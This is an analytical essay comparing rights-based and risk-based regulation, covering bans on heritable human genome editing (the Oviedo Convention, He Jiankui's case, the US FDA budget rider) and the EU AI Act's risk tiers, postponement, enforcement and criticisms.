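The ban has held so far, in that no government is known to have authorised a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. The only children known to come from embryos with intentionally edited nuclear DNA are the three whose births He Jiankui arranged in China, and a court sent him to prison for it. But most of the countries that forbid heritable editing are not bound by Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, and much of the enforcement comes from medical licensing and budget rules that do not grant anyone rights.

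### The rules on paper

The most complete count of these bans is in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), by Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues. They looked for legislation, regulations, guidelines, codes and treaties in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. They classified each country twice, once for heritable editing and once for laboratory research that does not use the edited embryo to start a pregnancy. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, by one of the same researchers, gives the full breakdown.

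| Policy | Heritable editing | Laboratory research only |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids it outright | 70 | 19 |
| Forbids it with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Permits it | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No relevant policy | 18 | 56 |
| Countries | 96 | 96 |

"Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing: The Global Policy Landscape" counts 78 countries with a policy on heritable editing, 75 of which forbid it. Two of its four authors work for the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing, but the team published the passages behind each classification so that readers can check them.

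The survey covers what the documents say, not whether countries can enforce them. *Response to Levrier re* (Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn, 2021), a reply to a critic by three of the survey's authors, states that they classified the texts and did not try to predict how courts or legislatures might treat them. The survey also counts a guideline as a prohibition, even if breaking it carries no penalty. An earlier survey of 39 countries, summarised in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, separated legislation from guidelines. It found 25 bans in legislation and four that rested only on guidelines, in China, India, Ireland and Japan.

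The 2020 figures are still standard. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) relies on them and reports that no country has officially endorsed a clinical trial, although South Africa's 2024 guidelines are more encouraging in tone than other countries' rules.

The Oviedo Convention accounts for a minority of the bans. It had 29 parties when the survey appeared, so at least 46 of the 75 prohibiting countries had not ratified it. By November 2025 it had 31, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine have signed the treaty but not ratified it. Austria, Belgium, Britain, Germany and Ireland have not signed it, and neither have Australia, Canada, Japan or the United States, which were also free to do so.

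Some countries outside the treaty have strict laws of their own. Germany, Canada and Australia forbid heritable changes to embryos by statute, according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024), and British law also prohibits clinical trials. A country's absence from the treaty is therefore weak evidence that it allows heritable editing.

Among the states that did join, Article 13 has been very durable. A state can opt out of articles that conflict with its existing law. *Convention on human rights and biomedicine*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists nine parties that have filed reservations or declarations, and it records no party leaving the treaty. Most of the filings concern who may donate tissue, Armenia's concerns the choice of a child's sex, and none concerns Article 13. However, a government that wanted the option of allowing embryo editing would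 probably not have ratified the treaty, so the parties are self-selected.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. His team edited the CCR5 gene in the couples' embryos. Two of the women became pregnant and gave birth to three children between them, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019).

China's 2003 ethical guidelines on embryonic stem cell research already prohibited clinical trials of heritable editing, but as Zou and colleagues point out, they set no criminal penalty for a breach. Ethics committees were supposed to stop such projects before they began. Prosecutors showed that the team had forged its ethics certificate, but Zou and colleagues also fault the institution's ethics committee for not following the regulations. They cite a Chinese professor who complains that members of such committees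 often have no relevant training and that nobody clearly supervises them.

He Jiankui announced his germline editing project himself in November 2018, around the time of an international gene-editing summit in Hong Kong, and the authorities then started an investigation. No inspector appears to have discovered the project earlier. By the time he announced it, the twins had been born and another woman was pregnant. If he had wanted money rather than scientific fame, he might have kept quiet, and the authorities might still not know.

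In December 2019, thirteen months after the announcement, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues from medical institutes received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. All three pleaded guilty.

The men were convicted of practising medicine without a licence. Soni (2024) argues in *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that this was the only charge available, because no Chinese law at the time prohibited gene editing. The court held that the men had pursued "personal fame and gain" and disrupted medical order. A licensing offence is a strange basis for punishing a violation of the children's rights, because a licensed fertility doctor could have edited the same embryos and exposed the children to the same risks, and presumably could not have been convicted of it.

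China's legislature closed the gap a year later. China Daily's *China ups IPR protection, lowers criminal liability age in new law amendment* (2020) reports that an amendment to the criminal law makes it an offence to illegally implant gene-edited or cloned human embryos into people or animals, with a sentence of up to seven years in prison. The amendment took effect on 1 March 2021. The offence is implanting the embryo, so scientists can still edit embryos in the laboratory.

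According to China Daily, the Civil Code that China adopted in May 2020 also includes provisions on human gene editing, meant to protect personality rights (a person's rights over such things as their body, health and name), ethics and the public interest. So China, which has no connection with the Oviedo Convention, has both a criminal ban and some rights language, but the prison sentences are in the criminal law.

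The new offence is hard to evaluate because nobody is known to have committed it. Wei Wensheng, a gene-editing researcher at Peking University, called the 2019 sentences "definitely a deterrent" in Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*. In *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, Li (2026) is less confident, warning that prosecutors will struggle to collect evidence from such specialised experiments and that sharing supervision among several agencies can leave gaps. The law also changes more slowly than the techniques, so some conduct is difficult to classify. For example, an embryo conceived with edited sperm may or may not count as a "gene-edited embryo".

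The Chinese ban is also less permanent than the European one. Ethical guidelines from July 2024 call any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible and forbid it "currently". They would allow regulators to consider it once scientists have resolved the safety problems, people understand the risks, benefits and alternatives, and society broadly agrees. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that He Jiankui has left prison and resumed gene-editing research without government support.

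### What does the enforcing?

Licensing may be the most effective control in practice, because patients can only get an edited embryo through a fertility clinic, and clinics need permission to operate. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses clinics and embryo research. It lets researchers edit embryos and keep them for up to 14 days, but it has not approved any clinical use. A British clinic also needs the authority's licence for ordinary IVF, so it would risk its whole business by illegally implanting an edited embryo.

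Russia shows that such a permission requirement can work without the Oviedo Convention, which Russia never signed. The biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness and argued that parents, not scientists, should decide. Zou and colleagues report that he has not gone ahead because the Russian authorities have not approved it. He Jiankui got around the same kind of control by deceiving people. Licensing therefore works much better against scientists who ask for permission than against those who don't.

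Funding rules are a weaker barrier because they don't stop private investors. China's national science foundation is not allowed to fund research on heritable editing. In the United States, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a clause in the federal budget, bars using federal money to create or destroy human embryos for research, and the National Institutes of Health will not fund germline editing. American scientists can still edit embryos with private money in most states.

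Soni notes that a guideline with no legal force can also have legal consequences, because a doctor who ignores it may lose their licence from a professional body. But this sanction would have meant little to He Jiankui, who was not a doctor. He lost his university post, which is a serious punishment for a scientist who needs a laboratory, but less so for one whom investors are willing to support.

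The most unusual control is American. No federal statute makes heritable editing a crime, but anyone who wants to test a new treatment on people must first send an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. Since December 2015, Congress has used the annual budget to stop the FDA from considering applications that involve heritable changes to an embryo. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* describes how the clause works in the bill for the 2027 budget year:

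1. The FDA may not spend money on receiving the application.
2. The application may not take effect.
3. Without an effective application, the trial cannot lawfully begin.

The FDA therefore never decides whether the treatment is safe, and even a company with excellent data would have no regulator to submit it to.

However, the clause depends on Congress renewing it. Section 703 of the U.S. Congress' *Continuing Appropriations, Agriculture* (2026) limits the act's money to the current budget year unless the act says otherwise, and restrictions on spending that money normally expire with it. The House has kept the ban in its bill for 2027, according to Seed Today's *House approves FY27 agriculture spending bill*. If a future Congress left the clause out, perhaps as part of an unrelated budget deal, the FDA could start weighing the risks and benefits of heritable editing as it does for other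 treatments. Congress would not have to repeal a right, because the clause only restricts how the FDA may spend its money.

The clause has nevertheless survived for more than ten years. One reason may be that politicians can keep it without making any argument, but would have to argue openly for gene-edited babies to remove it. It is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a prohibition lasts only if it protects a right.

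None of these controls gives the future child or her descendants anything to enforce. A clinic answers to the regulator for its licence conditions, and a scientist answers to the funder for the conditions of a grant. Even the Oviedo Convention, which refers to human rights, leaves penalties to national law. Individuals cannot take a breach of it to the European Court of Human Rights. Under Article 29 of the convention, the court can only give advisory opinions on what the treaty means, and only governments and the treaty's committee can request them.

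### New pressure on the ban

Most of the recent pressure on the ban comes from people who want to keep it for now but not forever. In May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members mostly work on treatments for existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that work, so they have both commercial and ethical reasons for caution.

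A moratorium is stricter than no rule but weaker than Article 13, because it invites people to reopen the question in 2035. Other scientific bodies have used similarly provisional language. *Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of "Othering"* (Lau, 2023) reports that the organisers of the 2023 international summit called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted", which kept the practical rule the same but meant the society no longer treated it as settled.

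The science is also improving. In 2026, a team led by the Columbia University geneticist Dieter Egli edited two places in the DNA of human zygotes, or single-cell embryos, using base editing, which changes individual letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. The team wanted to show that base editing could avoid the damage that CRISPR had caused in earlier embryo experiments, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*. Nobody implanted the embryos. A laboratory at the University of Cambridge is also using base editing, as a photograph in KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* shows.

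Alexis Komor, a pioneer of gene editing, told Scientific American that Egli's team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among researchers. She called the work a gateway to editing for enhancement. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos for genetic disorders, supported the research. The federal government refuses to pay for such work, but a gap in the funding rules lets companies with an interest in the fertility market pay for it instead.

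Other companies are more explicit about their goal. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up run by Cathy Tie, wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. It has been testing its technology on cells, which is legal, but the budget clause would prevent it from treating patients in the United States. It would need Congress to drop the clause or another country to allow the treatment.

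Three-person IVF, a related technique, suggests what might happen then. Doctors replace the mother's mitochondria with a donor's so that she does not pass on a mitochondrial disease, and daughters can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA on to their own children. The United States prohibits the technique, but the news site STAT found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to fertility tourists, according to Kennedy's November 2026 summary for the Center for Genetics and Society. Kennedy writes that clinics have also long promoted it to patients who are not at risk of passing on such a disease, without evidence that it helps them.

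Lau had predicted something similar for gene editing. She argued that poorer countries may have little reason to follow international recommendations if medical tourism brings in money, and the World Health Organization cannot force them to comply.

### How much does the rights framing explain?

The rights framing is probably not the main reason people don't edit embryos for reproduction, since edited babies are almost unknown even in countries without it. The only known cases anywhere are the three from He Jiankui's experiments. Of the 106 countries in the 2020 survey, 28 had no policy on heritable editing, and none of those 28 has had a known birth from an edited embryo, so something other than law must be holding people back there.

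Safety is probably the main reason the ban has largely held. An edit can miss its target or damage the DNA around it, and the resulting child may live with the consequences for eighty years. Most doctors would refuse to take that risk even without a ban, if only because a badly injured child would end their careers. Safety does not explain everything, since He Jiankui went ahead despite the risks. But his case fits the view that cautious people would have held back anyway and that the law matters mainly for the others.

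Embryo screening also removes much of the need for germline editing, as van Beers argued in defence of the ban. If two healthy parents each carry one copy of the variant that causes cystic fibrosis, each of their embryos has a one in four chance of having the disease. With eight embryos, they can expect about six without it, and the chance that all eight are affected is about 1 in 65,000. One faulty copy is enough to cause Huntington's disease, so each embryo of an affected parent usually has a one in two chance of having it. A couple with three embryos would then have a one in eight chance that all were affected, though they could usually try again.

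Lau adds that clinics would have to screen edited embryos anyway and would discard any in which the edit had failed. For most couples, editing would therefore add cost and risk to a procedure that already solves their problem.

This keeps demand low, but perhaps not for long. He Jiankui found eight couples willing to take part even though the edit was not needed to treat a disease in their embryos. Patients kept alive by new gene therapies can still pass on the mutations that made them ill, as KSL reported, so more people with serious genetic diseases may want children. If editing could make children taller or cleverer, screening would be a much poorer substitute, and far more parents might be interested.

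A shortage of capable clinics is a less convincing explanation. He Jiankui needed only a small team and access to an IVF clinic, and many countries have plenty of those. Very few teams could edit an embryo *safely*, but that is part of the safety explanation.

Three-person IVF helps to separate these explanations because demand for it and the technical ability to do it already exist. Clinics offer it where the law is lax, which suggests that prohibitions have an effect where they apply but also push some of the practice elsewhere. The same would probably happen if editing became as easy to sell. The wording of the ban would then matter less than whether a country had one and enforced it. The comparison is imperfect, since three-person IVF replaces mitochondria and leaves the nuclear DNA unchanged, and some governments regard it as much less objectionable.

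He Jiankui's case also suggests that criminal penalties might deter violations. The only known violation took place in China, where the ban carried no criminal penalty until the government added one in response. But this is a single case, and China was also a leader in embryo-editing research at the time, so it doesn't prove that a stronger law would have stopped him.

The rights framing may still matter a great deal once safety is no longer an obstacle. Suppose Origin Genomics shows that its edits are reliable and that the benefits outweigh the risks. Under the Chinese guidelines, that would remove one of the main objections. In the United States, it would give Congress a good reason to drop the budget clause. In a country that has ratified the Oviedo Convention, it would have no legal effect, because Article 13's ban does not depend on whether editing is safe. To allow editing, the government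 would have to persuade the other parties to amend the treaty or else leave it, which Article 37 allows on a few months' notice.

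## How has the EU's risk-based AI law fared?

Most of the AI Act's risk-based rules do not apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first bans took effect in February 2025. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2027.

Each of the Act's four tiers has its own rule. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists the hiring software in the table among its high-risk examples.

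| Tier | Example | Rule | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Software that reads employees' emotions from their faces | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
| High risk | Software that ranks job applications | Allowed if the seller and the user meet a list of duties | December 2027 |
| Limited risk | A customer service chatbot | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine | August 2026 |
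| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No specific duties | None |

### A hiring program under the Act

Suppose a software company develops a program that ranks job applications, and a public hospital buys it to recruit nurses. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

The company first has to work out whether its program is high-risk. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the Act exempts programs that pose no significant risk, such as one that only converts CVs into a standard format. A company that relies on this exemption makes the judgement itself, writes down its reasons and registers the program in an EU database. This company could not use the exemption, because its program profiles people, and a program on the list that does so always counts as high-risk.

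The company must next manage the program's risks. In testing, it might find that the program gives a low rank to applicants with gaps in their employment, which puts mothers at a disadvantage. The company would have to correct this in the design as far as technically feasible and control any risk it could not remove. It must also examine its training data for bias. To find out whether the program disadvantages an ethnic group, it may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR protects as sensitive data. The Act lets the company use such data if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, but the company must delete the sensitive data afterwards. In 2026 the European Union extended this permission to deployers and to the makers of other AI systems. The Act has thus loosened a data protection rule to reduce discrimination.

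The company then documents how it built and tested the program, and writes instructions that state the program's accuracy and known risks. Before selling the program, the company must check that it meets the Act's requirements. This check is called a conformity assessment, and for hiring software the company does it itself. Among the uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor. The company signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and kettles, and registers the program.

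The Act also requires human oversight. The company must design the program so that a person can understand its limits and can ignore its ranking or stop it, and the hospital must assign oversight to trained staff who have the authority to do this. The experiments on human reviewers suggest that this may achieve little. A recruiter who reads only the top 40 of 400 applications will also never see an excellent nurse ranked 200th.

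Because the hospital is a public body, it must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses the program. It must describe how and how often it will use the program, whom this will affect, what could go wrong for them, who will oversee the program and how people can complain. It then sends the results to the authority. A supermarket chain that used the same program to recruit cashiers would not have to do this assessment, but a bank that uses AI to score borrowers would, whether it is public or private.

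### What a rejected applicant can do

The hospital must tell applicants that it uses the program. This could be a real improvement for someone like the Austrian electricity customer, who had to guess that software had refused him. But his supplier was already breaking a similar duty under the GDPR, so a duty to inform people does not guarantee that they will find out.

A nurse who learns of the program and suspects it was unfair has two rights under the Act. One is to complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks whether products on sale are lawful. The authority must take her complaint into account in its work, but the Act does not entitle her to a decision on her case.

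She can also ask the hospital for an explanation. Article 86 gives this right to people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital must explain the program's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it also applies when a human made the decision with the program's help, but it is weaker in that it does not let her contest the decision or have someone reconsider it.

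The postponement has probably delayed this right too. The EU did not postpone Article 86 itself, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying hiring software as high-risk don't start until December 2027.

### Bans inside a risk-based law

The Act now bans nine practices. Eight of the bans date from February 2025:

- harmful manipulation
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability
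- social scoring
- predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- reading emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or political opinions
- live facial recognition and similar identification by the police in public places

The AI Act's ninth ban, on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

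In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the legislature gives three reasons for these bans, only the last of which is about rights: the practices are particularly harmful and abusive, contrary to certain EU values, and in breach of certain fundamental rights.

The wording of the bans is just as mixed. The ban on manipulation includes a risk test, since it applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban on collecting faces has no harm condition or exceptions, so it comes closest to an absolute right. The ban on live identification resembles a qualified right, because the police may still use the technology to look for a kidnapped child, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or find the suspect of a serious crime, if national law allows it and a court or independent authority approves.

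The same technology can also fall into different tiers. A camera system that reads emotions is high-risk when a shop uses it on customers and banned when the shop uses it on staff. The software may be equally unreliable in both cases, but an employee usually can't afford to walk out as a customer can. The ban seems to depend more on this difference in power than on any measurement of harm.

### Does the postponement show that risk-based rules are fragile?

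The Commission proposed changes to both the AI Act and the GDPR on 19 November 2025. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council failed to agree on the AI Act changes in April 2026 but did so in May. The duties for uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring now start 16 months late. Those for AI in products such as lifts and toys start a year late, on 2 August 2028.

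The delay can last much longer for a particular product, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. The 2026 amendment clarifies that a system qualifies if even one unit is on the market by then. A company could sell a single copy of its hiring program in November 2027 and still be selling the same version to private employers in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, as long as it made no significant change to the design. The exemption may matter less than it first appears, because most software companies change their products often, but it rewards a company for leaving an old system unchanged.

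The lack of technical standards was a good reason for the delay, since a company can hardly show that a risk is "acceptable" if nobody has explained how to measure it. The other reason was that national authorities were not ready. This reflects less well on the member states, whose governments were responsible for setting up those authorities and then voted on the extra time.

The amendment also changed the content of some rules. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. AI in machinery moved from the Act's main requirements to separate rules for machines. Still, the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause in AI regulation, and most of the high-risk duties remain in the text.

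Article 22 has done better so far. The member states want to keep the right it opens with, although they would make it easier for companies to rely on the contract exception, and Parliament has yet to take a position. One could conclude that a right is more durable than a set of risk-based duties.

This comparison is weak evidence, however. The negotiators on the AI law had a deadline, because without an agreement the high-risk duties would have started in August with no standards to follow. Missing a date in the GDPR negotiations would have had no comparable consequence. Article 22 had also applied for eight years and produced court rulings that people relied on, whereas nobody had yet benefited from the high-risk duties. A risk-based rule that had applied since 2018 might have been just as hard to change.

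If the Council's text becomes law, companies will permanently have an easier way around Article 22. The hiring company's duties have been delayed but should take effect in December 2027, largely as the legislature wrote them in 2024. Which rule is weakened more will depend on whether the EU postpones those duties again.

The bans in Article 5 are a slightly better comparison, because they belong to the same law and went through the same negotiation. The legislators did not postpone any of the existing bans, perhaps because these were already in force and needed no technical standards. But the same was true of the duty to train staff, and the legislators weakened it anyway. Something else may therefore have protected the bans, perhaps politicians' reluctance to defend social scoring in public.

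### Has anyone enforced the bans?

No authority appears to have fined a company under Article 5, or ordered one to stop a banned practice, in the 22 months since the first bans took effect. Fines have been possible only since August 2025.

The closest case involves Myndoor, a start-up near Milan that sells a plug-in for the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. Employees who choose to use it receive an estimate of their stress, which the software infers from the messages they write. Employers could also ask for a weekly report on their staff's overall stress level if at least ten employees were using the plug-in. Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, read about the company in the press and inspected it in June 2025. Eleven months later, in its *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), the authority warned Myndoor against giving employers such reports.

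When Italy's data protection authority warned an AI startup, it cited the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work but acted under its GDPR powers. It also relied on a 1970 Italian law that forbids employers to collect information irrelevant to the job. The authority imposed no fine because only one company had ever received a report and that company could not have identified individual employees, according to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026).

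A case based on the AI Act alone might have failed. Myndoor's software analyses text, and under the Commission's guidelines the ban on inferring emotions covers only software that uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The older employment law forbids employers to have the information, however they obtain it.

Denmark is probably the best prepared member state. In May 2025 it became the first to pass a law implementing the Act, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. Its Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) supervises five of the bans, including those on social scoring and emotion recognition, while the data protection authority supervises those on crime prediction and biometric categorisation, according to the agency's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis*. The agency has completed its first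 inspections for banned practices, in telemarketing and other areas, according to its *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026).

In July 2026, almost a year after the deadline for appointing national authorities, Italy was still settling those authorities' powers, and Garante Privacy (2026) was reviewing a draft decree on them. This may help explain why the Garante used the GDPR against Myndoor.

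The Commission enforces the separate rules on general-purpose AI models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine their makers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while Austria's data protection authority has 58. In October, Euronews treated incidents at AI laboratories as the first real test of the Act (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

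The Commission's AI Office will also supervise many ordinary products. If the company behind the hiring program had also built the underlying language model, the AI Office alone would generally supervise the company. A national authority that wanted action would have to ask the AI Office, which would have up to four months to say whether it intended to act. The 2026 amendment calls on the Commission to give the office enough permanent, technically qualified staff, but leaves the number to the budget.

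GDPR enforcement began faster. France fined Google €50 million in January 2019, eight months after the law took effect. But data protection authorities had already existed for decades, while many of the AI Act's supervisors are new to the job. The lack of fines under the AI Act could also mean that companies dropped their banned products in time. It is hard to tell, because journalists prompted the Myndoor inspection, and employees can't complain about mood monitoring they don't know is happening.

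The high-risk duties have no enforcement record at all, because nobody can breach them yet.

### Can a company weigh other people's rights?

Some critics objected to the Act's approach before the Commission presented its proposal in April 2021. That March, the digital rights network EDRi published *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, by three members of the campaign group Access Now (Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé, 2021). They argued that companies would weigh their own business risks against other people's fundamental rights, and would have an interest in playing down the danger. They wanted anyone developing or using AI to show through an impact assessment that it does not violate human rights. They thought no safeguard could be enough for some uses, such as remote biometric identification and software that guesses people's gender, and called for a ban on these.

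Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta make a similar complaint about the finished law in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*. They argue that the AI Act is less able to protect human rights because it moves away from the GDPR's rights-based approach.

They worry about cases like the hiring program. Suppose the company can easily remove most of the disadvantage to mothers, but removing the rest would make the program noticeably worse at finding good nurses. The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and then checks its own work. It may decide conscientiously, but it wants to sell the program, and the mothers have no part in the decision.

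Most rights are qualified, and the EU Charter includes the freedom to conduct a business, so it goes too far to claim that rights can never be balanced against companies' interests. The better objection is that the AI Act often lets a company do the balancing first, and an authority may not review the result later. When a court applies the proportionality test, the party that wants to limit a right has to convince a judge.

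Supporters of the Act have two good replies. First, the Act leaves the GDPR in place, so nurses whom the hospital rejected by software alone could still rely on the GDPR's Article 22, whatever the program's risk tier. Second, fundamental rights have a role in the Act itself. *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* (2026) argues that they serve as legal thresholds and procedural triggers. Hiring software, for example, is high-risk largely because it can threaten people's rights, and this classification triggers the company's duties. But this kind of trigger doesn't give the nurse a claim against the company.

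The critics also got part of what they asked for. The Act bans some practices outright and requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights. But it does not ban all remote biometric identification, and the supermarket chain does not have to make that assessment.

### Did anyone measure the risks?

Ebers criticizes the Act from the opposite side. He supports risk-based regulation but thinks that important parts of the Act are not truly risk-based, so it regulates some areas too much and others too little. He argues that the legislature relied on little empirical evidence, did not weigh risks against benefits, and fixed the risk categories in advance instead of having systems judged case by case. A program that sorts ten job applications a year for a bakery therefore falls into the same tier as one that sorts a million for a recruitment agency. The agency's program would stay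 in that tier even if it were fairer than human recruiters.

One reply is that the legislature never meant to rely mainly on measurement. The legal scholars Vargas and De Gregorio observe that EU digital policy traditionally based risk regulation on scientific evidence but increasingly bases it on constitutional values, such as fundamental rights and democracy. Those values seem a reasonable basis for banning social scoring, which people can find degrading without seeing statistics. They are a less convincing basis for the high-risk tier, because a law presented as matching its duties to the size of a risk should rest on some estimate of that size.

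Fixed categories also have practical advantages. The hiring company can look up its duties before it starts work, and a small authority does not have to investigate every program to find out which rules apply.

Ebers thinks the EU can repair the Act with tools it already contains, including guidelines, technical standards and the Commission's power to amend the list of high-risk uses. The bans in Article 5 are harder to adapt because changing them takes new legislation. The 2026 amendment moved the Act somewhat closer to what he wants. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component" because, under the old one, more products could count as high-risk than the legislators thought a risk-based approach justified. It did not add a comparison of risks and benefits for high-risk systems.

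The two criticisms can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The campaigners fear that companies will weigh rights against other interests, while Ebers complains that the Act does not weigh benefits. The Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but sets no level, so the hiring company can let its own convenience influence its judgement of what is acceptable. Yet it has no formal way to show that its program benefits applicants. An open comparison of risks and benefits might partly answer both complaints, provided someone other than the company checked it.

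### Is the rights language only a cover?

Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, reject the idea that rights drive EU digital law. They argue that the language of rights in both the AI Act and the GDPR is "rhetorical cover" for managing systemic risks and keeping institutions stable. They trace this approach to Europe's long experience of balancing the interests of many separate states. They also compare European and American rules in five fields, from data privacy to misinformation. They argue that other democracies should not copy European rules merely because Europeans call them rights, though they do not claim that the American approach is better.

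The AI Act fits this account fairly well. The EU based it mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. Most of the Act's duties concern files, tests and declarations that companies prepare for authorities, and a person wronged by an AI system can do little under the Act itself.

The GDPR fits less well. Its legal basis is the treaty article on everyone's right to the protection of their personal data, and individuals have used it against institutions. The Austrian electricity customer won an order against a credit agency, and the refusal of CK's phone contract led to a ruling against blanket trade secrecy. Neither result did much to make institutions more stable. Even if governments adopted the GDPR partly to manage risk, they gave people claims that courts enforce.

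## Which kind of rule adapts better when the technology changes?

Drafters of both kinds of rule have failed to foresee new techniques. Governments agreed on Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention about 15 years before CRISPR, and the Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Courts can adapt a rule by reinterpreting it, official bodies by clarifying it, legislatures by amending it, and regulators by updating any parts that the legislature has empowered them to change.

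| Route | Example | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | The CJEU treats a credit score as a "decision" | Five years from complaint to ruling | Somebody has to bring a case |
| Clarification | The Council of Europe explains Article 13 | 22 months | Courts need not follow it |
| Amendment | The EU bans "nudification" apps | Under four months from the Council's proposal to signature | It opens the rest of the law to bargaining |
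| Delegated updating | The Commission adds a use to the AI Act's high-risk list | Three to six months for objections, plus preparation | It reaches only what the legislature listed |

The amendment was unusually fast. The AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

### Article 13 after CRISPR

In December 2015 the Council of Europe's bioethics committee promised to examine genome editing in light of the Oviedo Convention. In November 2020 it began re-examining Article 13 to decide whether to change the text because of the new techniques. In June 2021 it concluded that "the conditions were not met" for a change, according to the Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies* (2021). The committee cited the techniques' scientific aspects and ethical issues, but did not say what the conditions were.

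The committee did agree to clarify the meaning of the purposes that Article 13 permits ("preventive, diagnostic and therapeutic") and how the article applies to research. The committee's successor adopted the clarifications in June 2022 and presented them to the member governments' representatives that September.

The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) interprets the article as covering research as well as treatment. The official 1997 explanation required ethical approval for laboratory research that modifies sperm or eggs, and the 2022 document extended this requirement to embryos and to the cells from which sperm and eggs develop. It also tied "disease" to accepted medical standards, such as the World Health Organization's (WHO) International Classification of Diseases. This makes the article slightly adaptable, because the WHO revises the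 classification as medicine changes.

The committee explained its decision to keep the text only briefly, so we have to guess at its reasons. One possible reason is that embryos still could not be edited safely in 2021, so an amendment would have allowed something that no responsible clinic could offer. Another is that Article 13 bans the aim of changing descendants' genomes, whatever the technique, so the ban remained just as clear after CRISPR made such changes easier.

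A rule can be adaptable even if a serious review leaves its text unchanged. But the committee named no conditions for changing the text, so nobody can tell what evidence would change its mind. The review also received little attention. Biopolitical Times' *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* (2022), from a group that supports the ban, welcomed the outcome and complained that the media had ignored it completely.

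### Mitochondrial replacement

Mitochondrial replacement, the technique behind three-person IVF, is harder to classify. In one version, pronuclear transfer, doctors fertilise an egg from the mother and another from a donor. They then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's fertilised egg with the parents' nuclear DNA. The child inherits roughly 20,000 genes from its parents in the usual way and 37 mitochondrial genes from the donor.

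If "genome" includes mitochondrial DNA, the change is heritable in a female embryo but almost never in a male one, because children normally inherit mitochondria only from their mother. A clinic that implanted only male embryos could therefore at least argue that Article 13 did not apply.

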